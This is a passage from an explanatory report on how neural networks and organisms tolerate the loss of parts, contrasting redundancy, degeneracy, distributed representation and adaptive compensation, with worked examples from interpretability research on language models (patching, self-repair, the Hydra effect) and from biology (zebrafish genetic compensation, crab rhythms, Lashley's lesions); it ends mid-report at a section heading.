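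Other work on recurrent networks also supports using such tests. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that even a two-neuron network could reach different solutions depending on its initial connections, and that testing how trained networks extrapolate revealed further differences. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found different internal structures in networks that had learned the same task, and recommends examining several training runs to separate general mechanisms from those particular to one run. A component that can be removed harmlessly from one network may therefore have no counterpart in another network that can be removed as safely.

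Mathematicians use "degenerate" in yet another way, for flat directions in the space of a model's parameters. Along a flat direction, parameters can change without affecting how well the model performs. Take a model that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and should return the input unchanged. Its error is zero whenever *ab* = 1, and one can measure the loss as

L = (ab − 1)²

At *a* = *b* = 1, the matrix of second derivatives has eigenvalues of 4 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising *a* and lowering *b* by the same amount, which leaves the loss unchanged to second order. Moving along the curve *ab* = 1, for instance to *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, keeps the loss at exactly zero. But setting either parameter to zero destroys the output. A flat direction therefore shows that some coordinated change is harmless, but every part may still be indispensable.

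Only degeneracy among the parts of one system can explain why that system keeps working after a part is removed. The other two uses of the term describe alternatives that the system could have had, and neither guarantees that the system contains a backup.

### Three conditions for showing degeneracy

Paclet and Duprat set three conditions for establishing degeneracy by experiment. Researchers must identify several solutions that produce the same behaviour, describe how each is organised internally, and test them in contexts for which they were not selected. The last condition is needed because copies and degenerate parts can behave alike in any single context.

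Among the studies reviewed, Powell and colleagues (2021) give the clearest example of similar rhythms responding differently to the same change. They studied the gastric mill, a set of teeth in a crab's stomach. Its chewing rhythm can be started by stimulating a particular neuron or by applying a peptide, a small protein-like molecule. The two rhythms are comparable but depend on different neurons and mechanisms, and they responded differently to a hormone. Powell and colleagues also manipulated the relevant conductance electronically and showed that the hormone acts on the same current in the same neuron in both cases, so the difference had to lie in the circuits. Input from a sensory nerve, however, affected both rhythms similarly.

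A researcher who had tested only the sensory nerve would have had no reason to distinguish the circuits. Paclet and Duprat call them redundant with respect to that perturbation and degenerate with respect to the hormone. But one clear difference rules out strict redundancy, so it is safer to say that the sensory test did not distinguish them.

The eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which attend to the two names in different ways, may be an example of degeneracy in a language model. They only partly meet the first condition. Several of the heads push the model towards the same answer, but measuring a head's contribution doesn't establish whether it could support that answer without the others. They also only partly meet the second condition, since their attention patterns show where they get their information but don't fully explain how a head that attends to "John" comes to favour "Mary".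 As for the third, Wang and colleagues selected the eight by their contributions on ordinary sentences of the task, where different mechanisms can give the same answer. Degeneracy is therefore a plausible account of the backups, but establishing it would require testing the individual heads on sentences where their mechanisms should give different answers.

### Is the line between copies and different parts arbitrary?

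Any two parts differ if examined closely enough. No two groups of nerve cells are identical, and even two attention heads with the same weights occupy different positions in the network. A critic can therefore object that "structurally different" applies to every pair of parts, and that whether parts count as redundant or degenerate depends only on how closely someone looks.

Some formal definitions are open to this objection. In *Notes on Degeneracy and Robustness*, Dey and Marchetti (2025) count two elements of a communication network as structurally distinct if the distance between them exceeds a threshold δ. Their degeneracy score for a task is the number of structurally distinct pairs in which both elements can perform the task acceptably. Suppose three elements can all do a task, and the distances between them are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The same three elements score 3 if δ is 0.1, 2 if δ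 is 0.3, and 0 if δ is 0.7.

Paclet and Duprat discuss a similar case from a 2024 review by Albantakis and colleagues, in which four neurons send signals to a fifth. If each signal alone is strong enough to make the fifth neuron fire, the review treats the four as redundant causes. If the signals are weaker and unequal, so that only certain combinations make it fire, the review calls those combinations degenerate. Only the strengths of the connections differ between the two cases, so whether the inputs count as structurally different depends on whether a part is defined to include its connection.

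The objection is right that no amount of structural detail marks a natural boundary. Paclet and Duprat respond by defining the distinction in terms of effects on an output. They treat degeneracy as a relation between a system, an output and a perturbation, and compare it to solubility. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, so we have to name a liquid when we call it soluble, but whether it dissolves in that liquid is a matter of fact.

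One of their examples is Cattaert and colleagues' (2026) simulation of a spinal circuit that controls an elbow. The circuit receives feedback from muscle spindles, which sense a muscle's length and how fast it stretches, and from tendon organs, which sense tension. Without tendon feedback, the model could still make smooth movements, though slower and over a smaller range, but it lost the pattern of three bursts of muscle activity that accompanies large, fast movements. Whether tendon feedback appears dispensable therefore depends on which of these outputs is examined. Tendon feedback also could not replace spindle feedback, without which the model made no valid movements.

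Paclet and Duprat go further and assume that parts with different structures must behave differently in some context, which they describe as a biological inference. This assumption fails for artificial networks. Some artificial neurons output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If you double such a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its input) and halve its outgoing weights, its effect on the rest of the network stays the same for every input. The original and altered neurons differ in structure, but no experiment on the model's behaviour could distinguish them.

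Whether two parts count as redundant or degenerate therefore depends on what researchers treat as a part, which output they measure, which inputs they use, and how large a difference they ignore. The distinction is not arbitrary, because once they have made these choices, the answer depends on how the parts behave, and other researchers can check it. Evidence for degeneracy is stronger than evidence for redundancy, since one reliable difference shows that two parts are not copies, while even many matching results cannot rule out a difference on some untested input.

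### Testing parts where their mechanisms disagree

Removing parts together cannot show whether they are exact copies or do the same job by different mechanisms. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) says that degeneracy explains why some brain injuries have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. But exact copies produce the same pattern when the output has a ceiling, so the pattern is evidence only that the parts' functions overlap.

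A better experiment starts from a hypothesis about how each part works and looks for inputs on which the hypotheses make different predictions. Suppose that one group of heads in a name-completion model suppresses every name that occurs more than once, while another suppresses only the most recent name. The two mechanisms would favour these names:

| Sentence | Suppress every repeated name | Suppress the most recent name |
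|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary |
| Mary and John went to the store. Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to | Neither | Mary |
| John was at home. John was thirsty, so Mary gave a drink to | Mary | John |

Both mechanisms give the right answer on the first sentence, so removing either one might not change the result. The second and third sentences distinguish them. The researcher removes one group, measures the model's preference on all three sentences, then restores that group and repeats the test with the other removed. If each group alone supports "Mary" on the first sentence and the results differ as predicted on the other two, the groups are degenerate for this task.

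The researcher has to test the groups separately because one mechanism can mask the other. If both are present on the third sentence, their effects may cancel, or the stronger may determine the answer. Both groups may also take information from the same earlier component. If that component passes on a wrong signal, heads with different mechanisms can produce the same error and look like copies. To find out what the heads themselves do, the researcher can hold the earlier component's output fixed at its value for an ordinary sentence and change only the information that the heads should treat differently.

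Choosing suitable inputs requires some idea of what the part does. Surgeons once cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and for years researchers believed that this had no effect on behaviour. Paclet and Duprat recount that deficits became apparent only in 1962, when Gazzaniga and colleagues gave these patients lateralised tests, which present information to one half of the brain at a time. In ordinary life both halves usually receive the same information, so general observation was unlikely to reveal that they could no longer share it.

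If parts are degenerate, a researcher has to explain each mechanism separately. A complete account of the heads that suppress repeated names would correctly predict the model's answer to the first sentence, even after someone removed those heads, because the other group gives the same answer. But it would predict the wrong answer to the third sentence once the other group determined the model's answer. Evidence about one mechanism applies to another only on inputs where researchers have shown that both produce the same answer.

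## Distributed representation: one function spread over many units

In a distributed representation, no single part can do the job alone, whereas redundant copies and degenerate parts can, at least under some conditions. When a distributed representation loses one part, no other part has to take over from it.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways a network of simple units, such as artificial neurons, can represent things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

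Suppose a network has to represent eight animals. A local code uses eight units, one per animal, so removing a unit erases only one animal. A distributed code can use just three units that are each on or off, since 2³ = 8. But removing one of the three leaves only four patterns, so every animal becomes indistinguishable from another one. Spreading a representation over several units therefore protects it only if there are more units than the code needs.

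Hinton and colleagues also explain why a network might benefit from spreading its representations. Suppose 100 on-off units encode the position of a dot in a square. In a local code, the units divide the square into a 10 × 10 grid, so a dot that moves straight across it passes through 10 distinguishable positions. In coarse coding, each unit responds to a dot anywhere in a large circular zone, and the zones overlap. If the radius of each zone is a fifth of the square's side, a line across the square passes through about 40 zones, ignoring the edges. The pattern of active units changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone, so the code distinguishes about 80 positions.

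Removing one unit from the grid creates a blind spot. In the coarse code, each point lies in about 12 zones, so losing one unit makes the code only about 1 percent less precise. The coarse code works as long as few dots appear at once. When many dots are close together, they activate the same units, and different arrangements of dots produce the same pattern of activity.

### Features as directions

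The activities of *n* units at one moment form a vector h. A feature, a property of the input that the network represents, can correspond to a direction v in this vector space. If v has length 1, the strength of the feature is v · h. In a local code, v has a weight of 1 for one unit and 0 for the rest, while in a distributed code many units have nonzero weights.

A network can represent more features than it has units if their directions are not all perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition. Two units have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share them at angles of 120 degrees:

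a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only feature a is present, the reading along a is 1 and the readings along b and c are −0.5. The negative readings do no harm if later units output zero for them. When a and b are both present, their vectors sum to (0.5, 0.87), and the reading along each falls to 0.5. Like coarse coding, superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

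Neither unit in this network has a single function. Removing unit 1 eliminates feature a, but b and c each still give a readout of 0.75 when present alone. Removing unit 2 does not affect a when it is present alone, but b and c both become (−0.5, 0), so later parts of the network cannot distinguish them.

### Removing units from a shared signal

Suppose 100 units share a signal of strength 1 equally. Each has a weight of 0.1 in the direction v, because the squared weights must sum to 1 (100 × 0.1² = 1), and the signal gives each an activity of 0.1. Each unit therefore contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the reading, so removing *k* units lowers the reading by *k* percent.

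A researcher can also remove the direction itself, by subtracting from the activity whatever part of it lies along v:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

The reading along v is now zero. Features in perpendicular directions keep their full strength, even though they use the same units, but removing a unit removes part of every feature that uses it.

Now suppose that a later component needs only half the signal. It outputs 1 if the reading is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

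| What the researcher removes | Signal left | Output of the later component |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 1 unit | 0.99 | 1 |
| 50 units | 0.50 | 1 |
| 51 units | 0.49 | 0 |
| The direction v | 0 | 0 |

Any 50 units can now be removed without a visible loss. Removing units 1 to 50 changes nothing, and neither does removing units 51 to 100, but removing all 100 destroys the output. The interaction is +1, the same as for two copies under a ceiling. But no unit is a copy of the function, because each supplies only a fiftieth of the signal the later component needs. Any set of 50 would be enough, but there are about 10²⁹ such sets and nearly all of them overlap, so it makes little sense to count them as separate backups.

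Because the units carry equal shares of this signal, one could replace another without changing it. The same is true of duplicate neurons whose outputs add, so the loss from removing units cannot distinguish the two arrangements. Overwriting one unit's activity with another's can distinguish them if the units also carry different amounts of other features, because it would corrupt those features.

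### Lashley's lesions

The American psychologist Karl Lashley tried to locate memory in the brain by destroying parts of rats' cortex, the brain's outer layer, and counting the rats' errors in mazes. Some rats had learned the maze before the operation, and others had to learn it afterwards. The lesions varied in location and size, and the largest destroyed more than half of the cortex.

In results Karl Lashley published in 1929, rats with larger lesions did worse in difficult mazes, while the lesion's location seemed to matter little. He called the effect of size "mass action" and also proposed "equipotentiality", the idea that different parts of a region can perform a function equally well. He did not extend this to every ability, and accepted that seeing patterns depended on a particular area.

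Another psychologist, Walter Hunter, objected in 1930 that a rat can use sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements to find its way through a maze. If separate areas of the cortex handle these senses, a larger lesion disables more of them, so errors would increase with lesion size even though each area had its own function. Lashley later tested this explanation by destroying the visual cortex of rats that were already blind. Their performance in the maze still got worse, so this area must have contributed something besides sight. His results also fit degeneracy, if different areas support different ways of solving the maze.

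Averages make these explanations hard to separate. Suppose that smell accounts for 70 percent of a rat's performance and three other senses for 10 percent each, and that each sense depends on its own quarter of the cortex. Destroying the quarter for smell reduces performance by 70 percent, and destroying any other quarter reduces it by 10 percent, so the average loss is 25 percent. If the function were spread evenly over the cortex, destroying any quarter would reduce performance by 25 percent. The averages are equal, so a researcher has to compare individual animals that have lesions of the same size in different places.

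A distributed code can also be confined to one part of the brain. Hinton and colleagues describe their representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Different modules represent different kinds of things, such as mental images and sentence structures, but within the image module the same units represent many different images. Memories in such a module would have no separate locations, because each connection helps to store many of them. Destroying the whole module, however, would specifically affect the kind of thing it represents.

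### Wagner's distributed robustness

Biologists use a similar term for something else. In 2005 Andreas Wagner compared two explanations for why organisms often survive the loss of a gene. One is that the genome contains a backup copy. The other, which he named distributed robustness, is that many different parts contribute to a function and can together compensate for the loss. He argued that this is at least as important as backup copies.

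Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, explain that distributed robustness can exist even when no two parts have the same function. The system survives because of how the parts' different jobs fit together. The 100 units in the earlier example, by contrast, all carry shares of one signal.

Félix and Wagner's main example is the vulva, the egg-laying organ of the nematode worm *C. elegans*. It develops from a row of six cells, three of which normally form vulval tissue in response to a signal from a nearby cell. Two proteins, GAP-1 and SLI-1, weaken the response at different steps and by different chemical means. Worms that lack only one of these proteins develop the normal pattern, but worms that lack both form too much vulval tissue. They suggest that exactly three cells form vulval tissue over a wide range of signal strengths. Losing one protein would then leave the signal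 within this range, while losing both would push it outside. Small changes within such a range have no visible effect, much as with the component that needed only half the signal.

Whitacre describes another way in which parts with different abilities can absorb a loss. Suppose one worker can do task A or B, and another can do B or C. If C needs more help while A has workers to spare, the second worker can move from B to C, and the first from A to B. This in effect moves spare capacity from A to C, even though neither worker can do both. If each worker could do only one task, spare workers on A couldn't help elsewhere.

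Wagner drew his evidence from large gene-deletion studies and from the way duplicate genes diverge over time. An earlier analysis, *Duplicate genes and robustness to transient gene knock-downs in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Conant and Wagner, 2004), used data from an experiment that temporarily suppressed more than 16,000 worm genes. Suppression had no detectable effect for 89 percent of the genes without a duplicate and 96 percent of those with one. If the two groups are otherwise comparable, about 89 of every 100 genes with a duplicate would have shown no effect even without it, and backup by duplicates would explain only about 7 of the 96 that showed none.

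This shows that copies explain few of the harmless losses, but not that distributed robustness explains the rest. A worm may not need a particular gene in the laboratory, or losing the gene may affect something nobody measured. Félix and Wagner also caution that many suppressions of this kind reduce a gene's function without eliminating it.

The argument from divergence is that duplicate genes often diverge quickly in sequence and function, and so become less able to replace each other. Dean and colleagues disagree, arguing from their yeast experiments that duplicate genes seldom come to behave like single-copy genes, even after very long periods. Félix and Wagner acknowledge that biologists still debate which of the two causes is more common.

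Distributed robustness includes several phenomena that this report treats separately. Félix and Wagner give the example of a cell that makes an important substance through a second pathway when the first is blocked, which is degeneracy. Another example is a feedback loop that regulates an enzyme, which is adaptive compensation if the loop raises the enzyme's activity after a loss elsewhere. Neither example requires many units to share a signal.

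### Changing a direction instead of a unit

To find out what a distributed signal does, a researcher has to change it in all its units together. This is possible with a narrower form of activation patching, which copies only the part of a component's activity that lies along one direction. Let h(A) and h(B) be the component's activities on prompts A and B. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the patched activity as

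h(B) + (v · h(A) − v · h(B)) v

The strength along v now has the value it had on prompt A, and everything perpendicular to v stays as it was on prompt B. Patching a subspace does the same for several directions at once.

The researcher still has to find the right direction. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by optimisation. The researcher guesses that the model uses some variable, such as which of two names comes first, and collects pairs of prompts that differ in that variable. An algorithm then adjusts v in many small steps until patching along v makes the model answer as if the variable had changed. In the 100-unit example, this search could find the signal even though no single unit looks important.

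### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues warn that patching can also succeed along a direction that the model does not use. Suppose two units in a component both have activity *x*, and the component outputs unit 1's activity minus unit 2's. The output is always 0, so *x* has no effect on the rest of the model. Let *x* be 1 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B. Copying both units from A to B leaves the output at 0, but copying only unit 1 changes it to 1 − 0 = 1, and the model may then respond as if the component normally passed on *x*.

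Unit 1 corresponds to the direction (1, 0), which is a combination of two others:

(1, 0) = ½ (1, 1) + ½ (1, −1)

Activity along (1, 1) differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, so this direction is disconnected. Activity along (1, −1) would affect the output but is zero on both prompts, so this direction is dormant. The patch takes the difference between the prompts along the disconnected direction and adds part of it along the dormant one.

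Makelov and colleagues expect such combinations in most MLP layers between two components that communicate a feature. These layers have many disconnected directions, because their hidden activity has far more dimensions than their output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 perpendicular directions in its hidden activity have no effect on its output.

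Makelov and colleagues found an example of this illusion in the name-completion task. Distributed alignment search produced a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer played a negligible role. They also found another direction for the same information, and this one held up in further tests of how the model used it. Makelov and colleagues argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

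The same effect might explain why a rank-1 change to a weight matrix can change a fact that a model gives, even when the fact does not appear to be stored there. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along a single direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit. The edit may therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, even if the original fact is stored elsewhere.

A backup contributes more when the model loses a component, whereas a dormant pathway may carry a signal only because the experimenter created activity that does not occur in normal use. A researcher could mistake a dormant pathway for a backup because both seem to offer another route to the same answer.

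Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, respond that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. In the two-unit component, for example, one could reasonably say that unit 1 represents *x* and raises the output, while unit 2 represents *x* and lowers it. This describes both units correctly, but patching unit 1 still counts as an illusion because the units' effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues also discuss this description, but think it unlikely that so many layers contain signals that cancel perfectly.

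Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how Makelov's group trained and evaluated its directions, though they credit the examples with advancing the field. So part of the dispute is about whether to say that a model represents something whose effects always cancel. On either view, patching unit 1 shows what would happen if it changed while unit 2 stayed the same. In a normal run, both change together and the output stays the same.

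Researchers can check for this by patching the whole component. If patching one direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has none, the direction may depend on a dormant pathway. They can also leave out the disconnected part of the direction when patching. In the two-unit example, this leaves only (1, −1), which has the same strength on both prompts, so the patch has no effect. Removing the direction is not a sufficient check, because zeroing unit 1 on prompt A changes the output from 0 to −1.

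The opposite error is also possible. Makelov and colleagues note that patching a direction that encodes a feature may have no effect, because the model also represents the feature elsewhere or because backup components respond to the change.

### Plotting the loss

To test whether a function is distributed, a researcher should remove both the suspected direction and increasing numbers of individual units. Ideally, the researcher should find the direction on one set of inputs, test it on another, and compare the result with the effect of removing random directions. If the signal lies along the suspected direction, removing that direction should eliminate the function, while removing a random one should usually have little effect.

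The researcher should then remove the units one at a time, in several random orders, and record both the strength of the signal and the final output. If 100 units share the signal equally, its strength falls by the same amount with each removal, whatever the order, even if the output stays the same until the 51st unit is removed. If each unit could instead perform the whole function alone, with a ceiling on their combined effect, the output would stay the same until the last unit was removed.

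It is important to plot each removal order separately, because averaging can hide a sudden loss. Suppose that one of 100 units carries the entire signal. In any single order, the signal disappears all at once when that unit is removed. But after *k* removals in random order, there is a *k* percent chance that the unit is already gone, so the average loss is *k* percent, the same as for an evenly shared signal.

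Most signals will lie somewhere between these extremes. If *v*ᵢ is the weight of unit *i* in the direction v, and the activity lies along v, removing that unit costs a share *v*ᵢ² of the signal. The effective number of units is

1 / Σ *v*ᵢ⁴

The effective number of units, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared shares, is 100 when 100 units have equal shares. If one unit has 64 percent of the signal and the other 99 divide the rest equally, the effective number is only about 2.4, even though all 100 units contribute. Removing the units with the largest shares first would quickly reveal this concentration.

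The researcher also has to check that the remaining units contribute as much as they did before. If they do, and the signal falls by each removed unit's share, the small loss from removing one unit can be explained without a backup. In that case, it was a mistake to ask what that unit did by itself. The three name movers in GPT-2 small do not fit this account. Without them, the model kept most of its score only because the remaining heads changed what they contributed.

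## Adaptive compensation: parts that act differently when another is removed

When 100 units share a signal and an experimenter removes one, the other 99 go on contributing what they did before. In adaptive compensation, a remaining part changes what it contributes, and the change offsets some of the loss. To detect this, a researcher measures part B's contribution to an output with part A present, then measures it again on the same input with A removed:

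response of B = B's contribution without A − B's contribution with A

B compensates for A if removing A lowers the output and B's response raises it. The eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small had a combined response of 1.11. For two copies that run side by side, the response is zero, even when a ceiling on their combined effect keeps the output from falling.

This definition leaves open why B's contribution changed. B need not contain any mechanism for detecting that A has gone.

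A trained language model's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt. If component A is ablated, another component B still applies the same function to its input, so its output changes only if its input does. Layers only pass information forward, so only components after A can respond. An organism can compensate more slowly by regulation, for example when a cell makes more of one protein after losing another. Retraining a damaged network is a different process because it changes the weights. If a researcher removes some heads and then retrains the model, a good score shows that training could find a solution without those heads, but the original model may have had no backup for them.

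### A mutation that does less harm than a knockdown

To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into messenger RNA (mRNA) and then translates the mRNA. Biologists can interfere with this through a mutation, which alters the gene so that the cell can no longer make a working protein from it, or through a knockdown, which blocks a later step and leaves the gene unchanged. For knockdowns in zebrafish, researchers often inject a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that binds to a particular mRNA and prevents its translation.

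A knockdown often does more damage than a mutation, even though it usually leaves some of the protein. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) examines this for *egfl7*, a gene involved in forming blood vessels. Fish embryos injected with a morpholino to knock down *egfl7* had severe vascular defects. Among fish with a mutation that shortens the protein from 277 amino acids to 77, fewer than 5 percent had brain haemorrhages. The rest looked normal, and mutants grew into fertile adults.

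The morpholino might have harmed the embryos in a way unrelated to *egfl7*, or the mutants might still have had some working protein. To test both possibilities, Rossi and colleagues injected the morpholino into the offspring of parents that each carried one normal and one mutant copy of the gene. On average, a quarter of such offspring inherit two mutant copies. If the morpholino were simply toxic, these mutants should have made up about a quarter of the embryos with vascular defects. If the mutants depended on leftover protein, the morpholino should have harmed them at least as often as the others. But only 3 of the 32 embryos with defects were mutants, and at half the dose only 1 of 42 was. A second knockdown method, which interferes with copying the gene into mRNA, also caused vascular defects.

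The researchers next compared the levels of more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos. Only Emilin3a differed significantly, and it was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. The mRNA levels of three emilin genes also rose in the mutants, but not after either kind of knockdown. Emilins share a functional segment with the Egfl7 protein, and injecting extra emilin mRNA along with the morpholino prevented circulatory defects in a significant proportion of embryos.

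The comparison shows that the mutants responded to the mutation. The knockdown embryos had the same emilin genes at their usual level of activity, and if that level had been enough to replace Egfl7, the knockdown would have been harmless too. The morpholino left about a fifth of the normal Egfl7, so the mutants lost more of the protein yet suffered less. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the emilins are at least partly responsible for the compensation, and expect that other genes also help. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* cites a similar case, in which zebrafish with a mutated actin gene make more of a related actin and have only mild muscle defects, while a knockdown causes severe muscle disease.

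Sometimes a related gene could compensate but does not. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* describes zebrafish that lack the muscle protein Smyd1b. Making the fish produce extra Smyd1a, a closely related protein, corrected their muscle defects, but the fish did not increase the activity of the smyd1a gene on their own. To establish compensation, a researcher therefore has to show both that the second part can take over the missing part's function and that it changed after the removal.

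### The trigger for the zebrafish response

El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, found that the rise in emilins is not a feedback response to the shortage of Egfl7 protein. When they supplied four kinds of zebrafish mutant, including the *egfl7* mutants, with normal mRNA for the protein each lacked, the related genes remained just as active as before.

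The trigger was the breakdown of the mutant mRNA. Many mutations put a stop signal too early in the mRNA, and cells destroy such mRNA. When El-Brolosy and colleagues disabled a protein that cells need to destroy it, the related genes no longer became more active. When they injected normal embryos with RNA that breaks down quickly, the related genes did become more active, even though these embryos had not lost any gene. *PTC-bearing mRNA elicits a genetic compensation response via Upf3a and COMPASS components* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) also traced compensation to mRNA with an early stop signal.

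El-Brolosy's group then deleted whole genes, or the DNA regions where copying into mRNA starts, so that the cells had no mutant mRNA to destroy. In most cases, expression of the related gene did not rise. In fish without *egfl7*, emilin expression rose less than in the original mutants, and the embryos had pronounced vascular defects. This is further evidence that the rise protects the original mutants.

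Compensation therefore depends on whether the mRNA breaks down. A morpholino blocks translation, and the other method used on *egfl7* stops the cell from completing the mRNA. Some other knockdowns cut mRNA into pieces, and *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* reports that cutting the mRNA of one actin gene raised the activity of another. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (2026) identifies a protein, ILF3, that connects this breakdown to gene activity in the nucleus.

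The response depends on how similar the RNA fragments are to other genes. In the mouse cells that El-Brolosy and colleagues examined, at least half of the genes with a similar sequence became more active, compared with at most 21 percent of other genes. Similar sequences often encode similar proteins, which would explain why the response tends to help. But the response can also make a gene more active when that gene can't do the missing gene's job.

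Biologists do not know how common this mechanism is. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports it in developing human nerve cells but not at a later stage, and *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* found no sign of it in wild yeast. Cells also have other ways to compensate. According to *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss*, the mouse protein Rpl22 destabilises the mRNA of its paralog Rpl22l1, so losing Rpl22 allows the level of Rpl22l1 to rise.

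### A later layer that grows in effect

Language models can compensate within a single run. McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they measured how much each layer contributed to the logit of the intact model's most likely token.

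They also measured each layer's total effect by resample ablation. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, and the two were only weakly correlated except in late layers.

To find out where the difference came from, McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every other layer. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the favoured token, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers that lowered the token's logit in the intact model lowered it less after the removal. The researchers call the increase in a later attention layer's contribution the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

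They then added up the changes in all later layers for every prompt and every possible removal. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes offset about 70 percent of the lost direct effect. At that rate, removing a layer with a direct effect of 2 would lower the logit by only 0.6. At some depths, the lost direct effect closely predicted the compensation, accounting for 92 percent of its variation at layer 23. Attention layers did much of the compensating after removals early in the network, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers whose direct effects had become less negative.

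### Repair across ordinary text

The Chinchilla experiment used only factual statements as prompts and removed whole attention layers, which is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda instead removed individual attention heads while several models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, processed ordinary text. For the Pythia and GPT-2 models, they used a million tokens from The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. Because a head often contributes little to most predictions, they focused on the 2 percent of tokens for which its direct effect was largest.

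Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. It was almost absent on some tokens, while on others it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the right token's logit. Some heads in Pythia-410M had large direct effects that bore no clear relation to the change in the logit after their removal. An average such as 70 percent is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen on a particular prompt.

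Rushing and Nanda divide self-repair into three parts:

self-repair = change in later heads + change in later MLP layers + effect of normalisation

The third part explains why attention heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair even though no other head or MLP receives their output. In this model, the heads and the MLP in a layer both read the residual stream as it was before that layer, so only the final normalisation could have produced the self-repair.

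### How normalisation hides a loss

Let S be the divisor in the final normalisation step, which is proportional to the stream's length, and let S′ be the divisor after an ablation. If nothing but the normalisation can respond, the change in a logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the removed head's direct effect. If removing the head shortens the stream, S/S′ is greater than 1, and the first term raises the logit when it is positive. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the stream shrinks enough to make S/S′ equal to 1.02. The change is then

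0.02 × 10 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31

A 2 percent change in the divisor has hidden 0.19 of the expected loss of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream shrinks because several components usually push towards the right token together. When a head has a large direct effect, its output then points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the sum. They checked this on the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. S/S′ was above 1 in 91 percent of cases under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation.

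They estimate that normalisation offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but call this figure a rough indication. It covers only the tokens with the largest direct effects, and they clipped each value to between 0 and 100 percent before averaging. Elsewhere they describe the 30 percent as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 0.5, self-repair is 0.3 and normalisation offsets 0.15, then normalisation offsets 30 percent of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair.

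Normalisation changes the contributions of all remaining components without changing their outputs. To separate this effect from a response by a particular head or MLP layer, a researcher has to calculate contributions in both runs using the divisor from the intact run, as Rushing and Nanda do.

### Neurons that erase less

The MLP part of self-repair comes largely from erasure, in which a later component partly cancels what an earlier one wrote. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, so that together they add 0.3*x*. If removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, the logit falls by only 0.3*x*, and self-repair is 0.7*x*. The neuron's contribution rises from −0.7*x* to 0, which meets the definition of compensation, although the neuron was already offsetting the head before the removal.

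Rushing and Nanda looked for such neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They removed a head just before this layer and, for each token, picked out the neuron that offset the most of the removal's effect. Most of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the removal. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so its total effect would not have revealed the neurons that were lowering it.

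A few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the layer's 11,008 offset at least 10 percent of the removed head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. But the important neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. About 40 percent of the neurons in the layer also changed a little, and many of these changes cancelled out, so adding up only the largest repairs can give a total greater than the repair by the whole layer.

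### Adjacent layers that oppose each other

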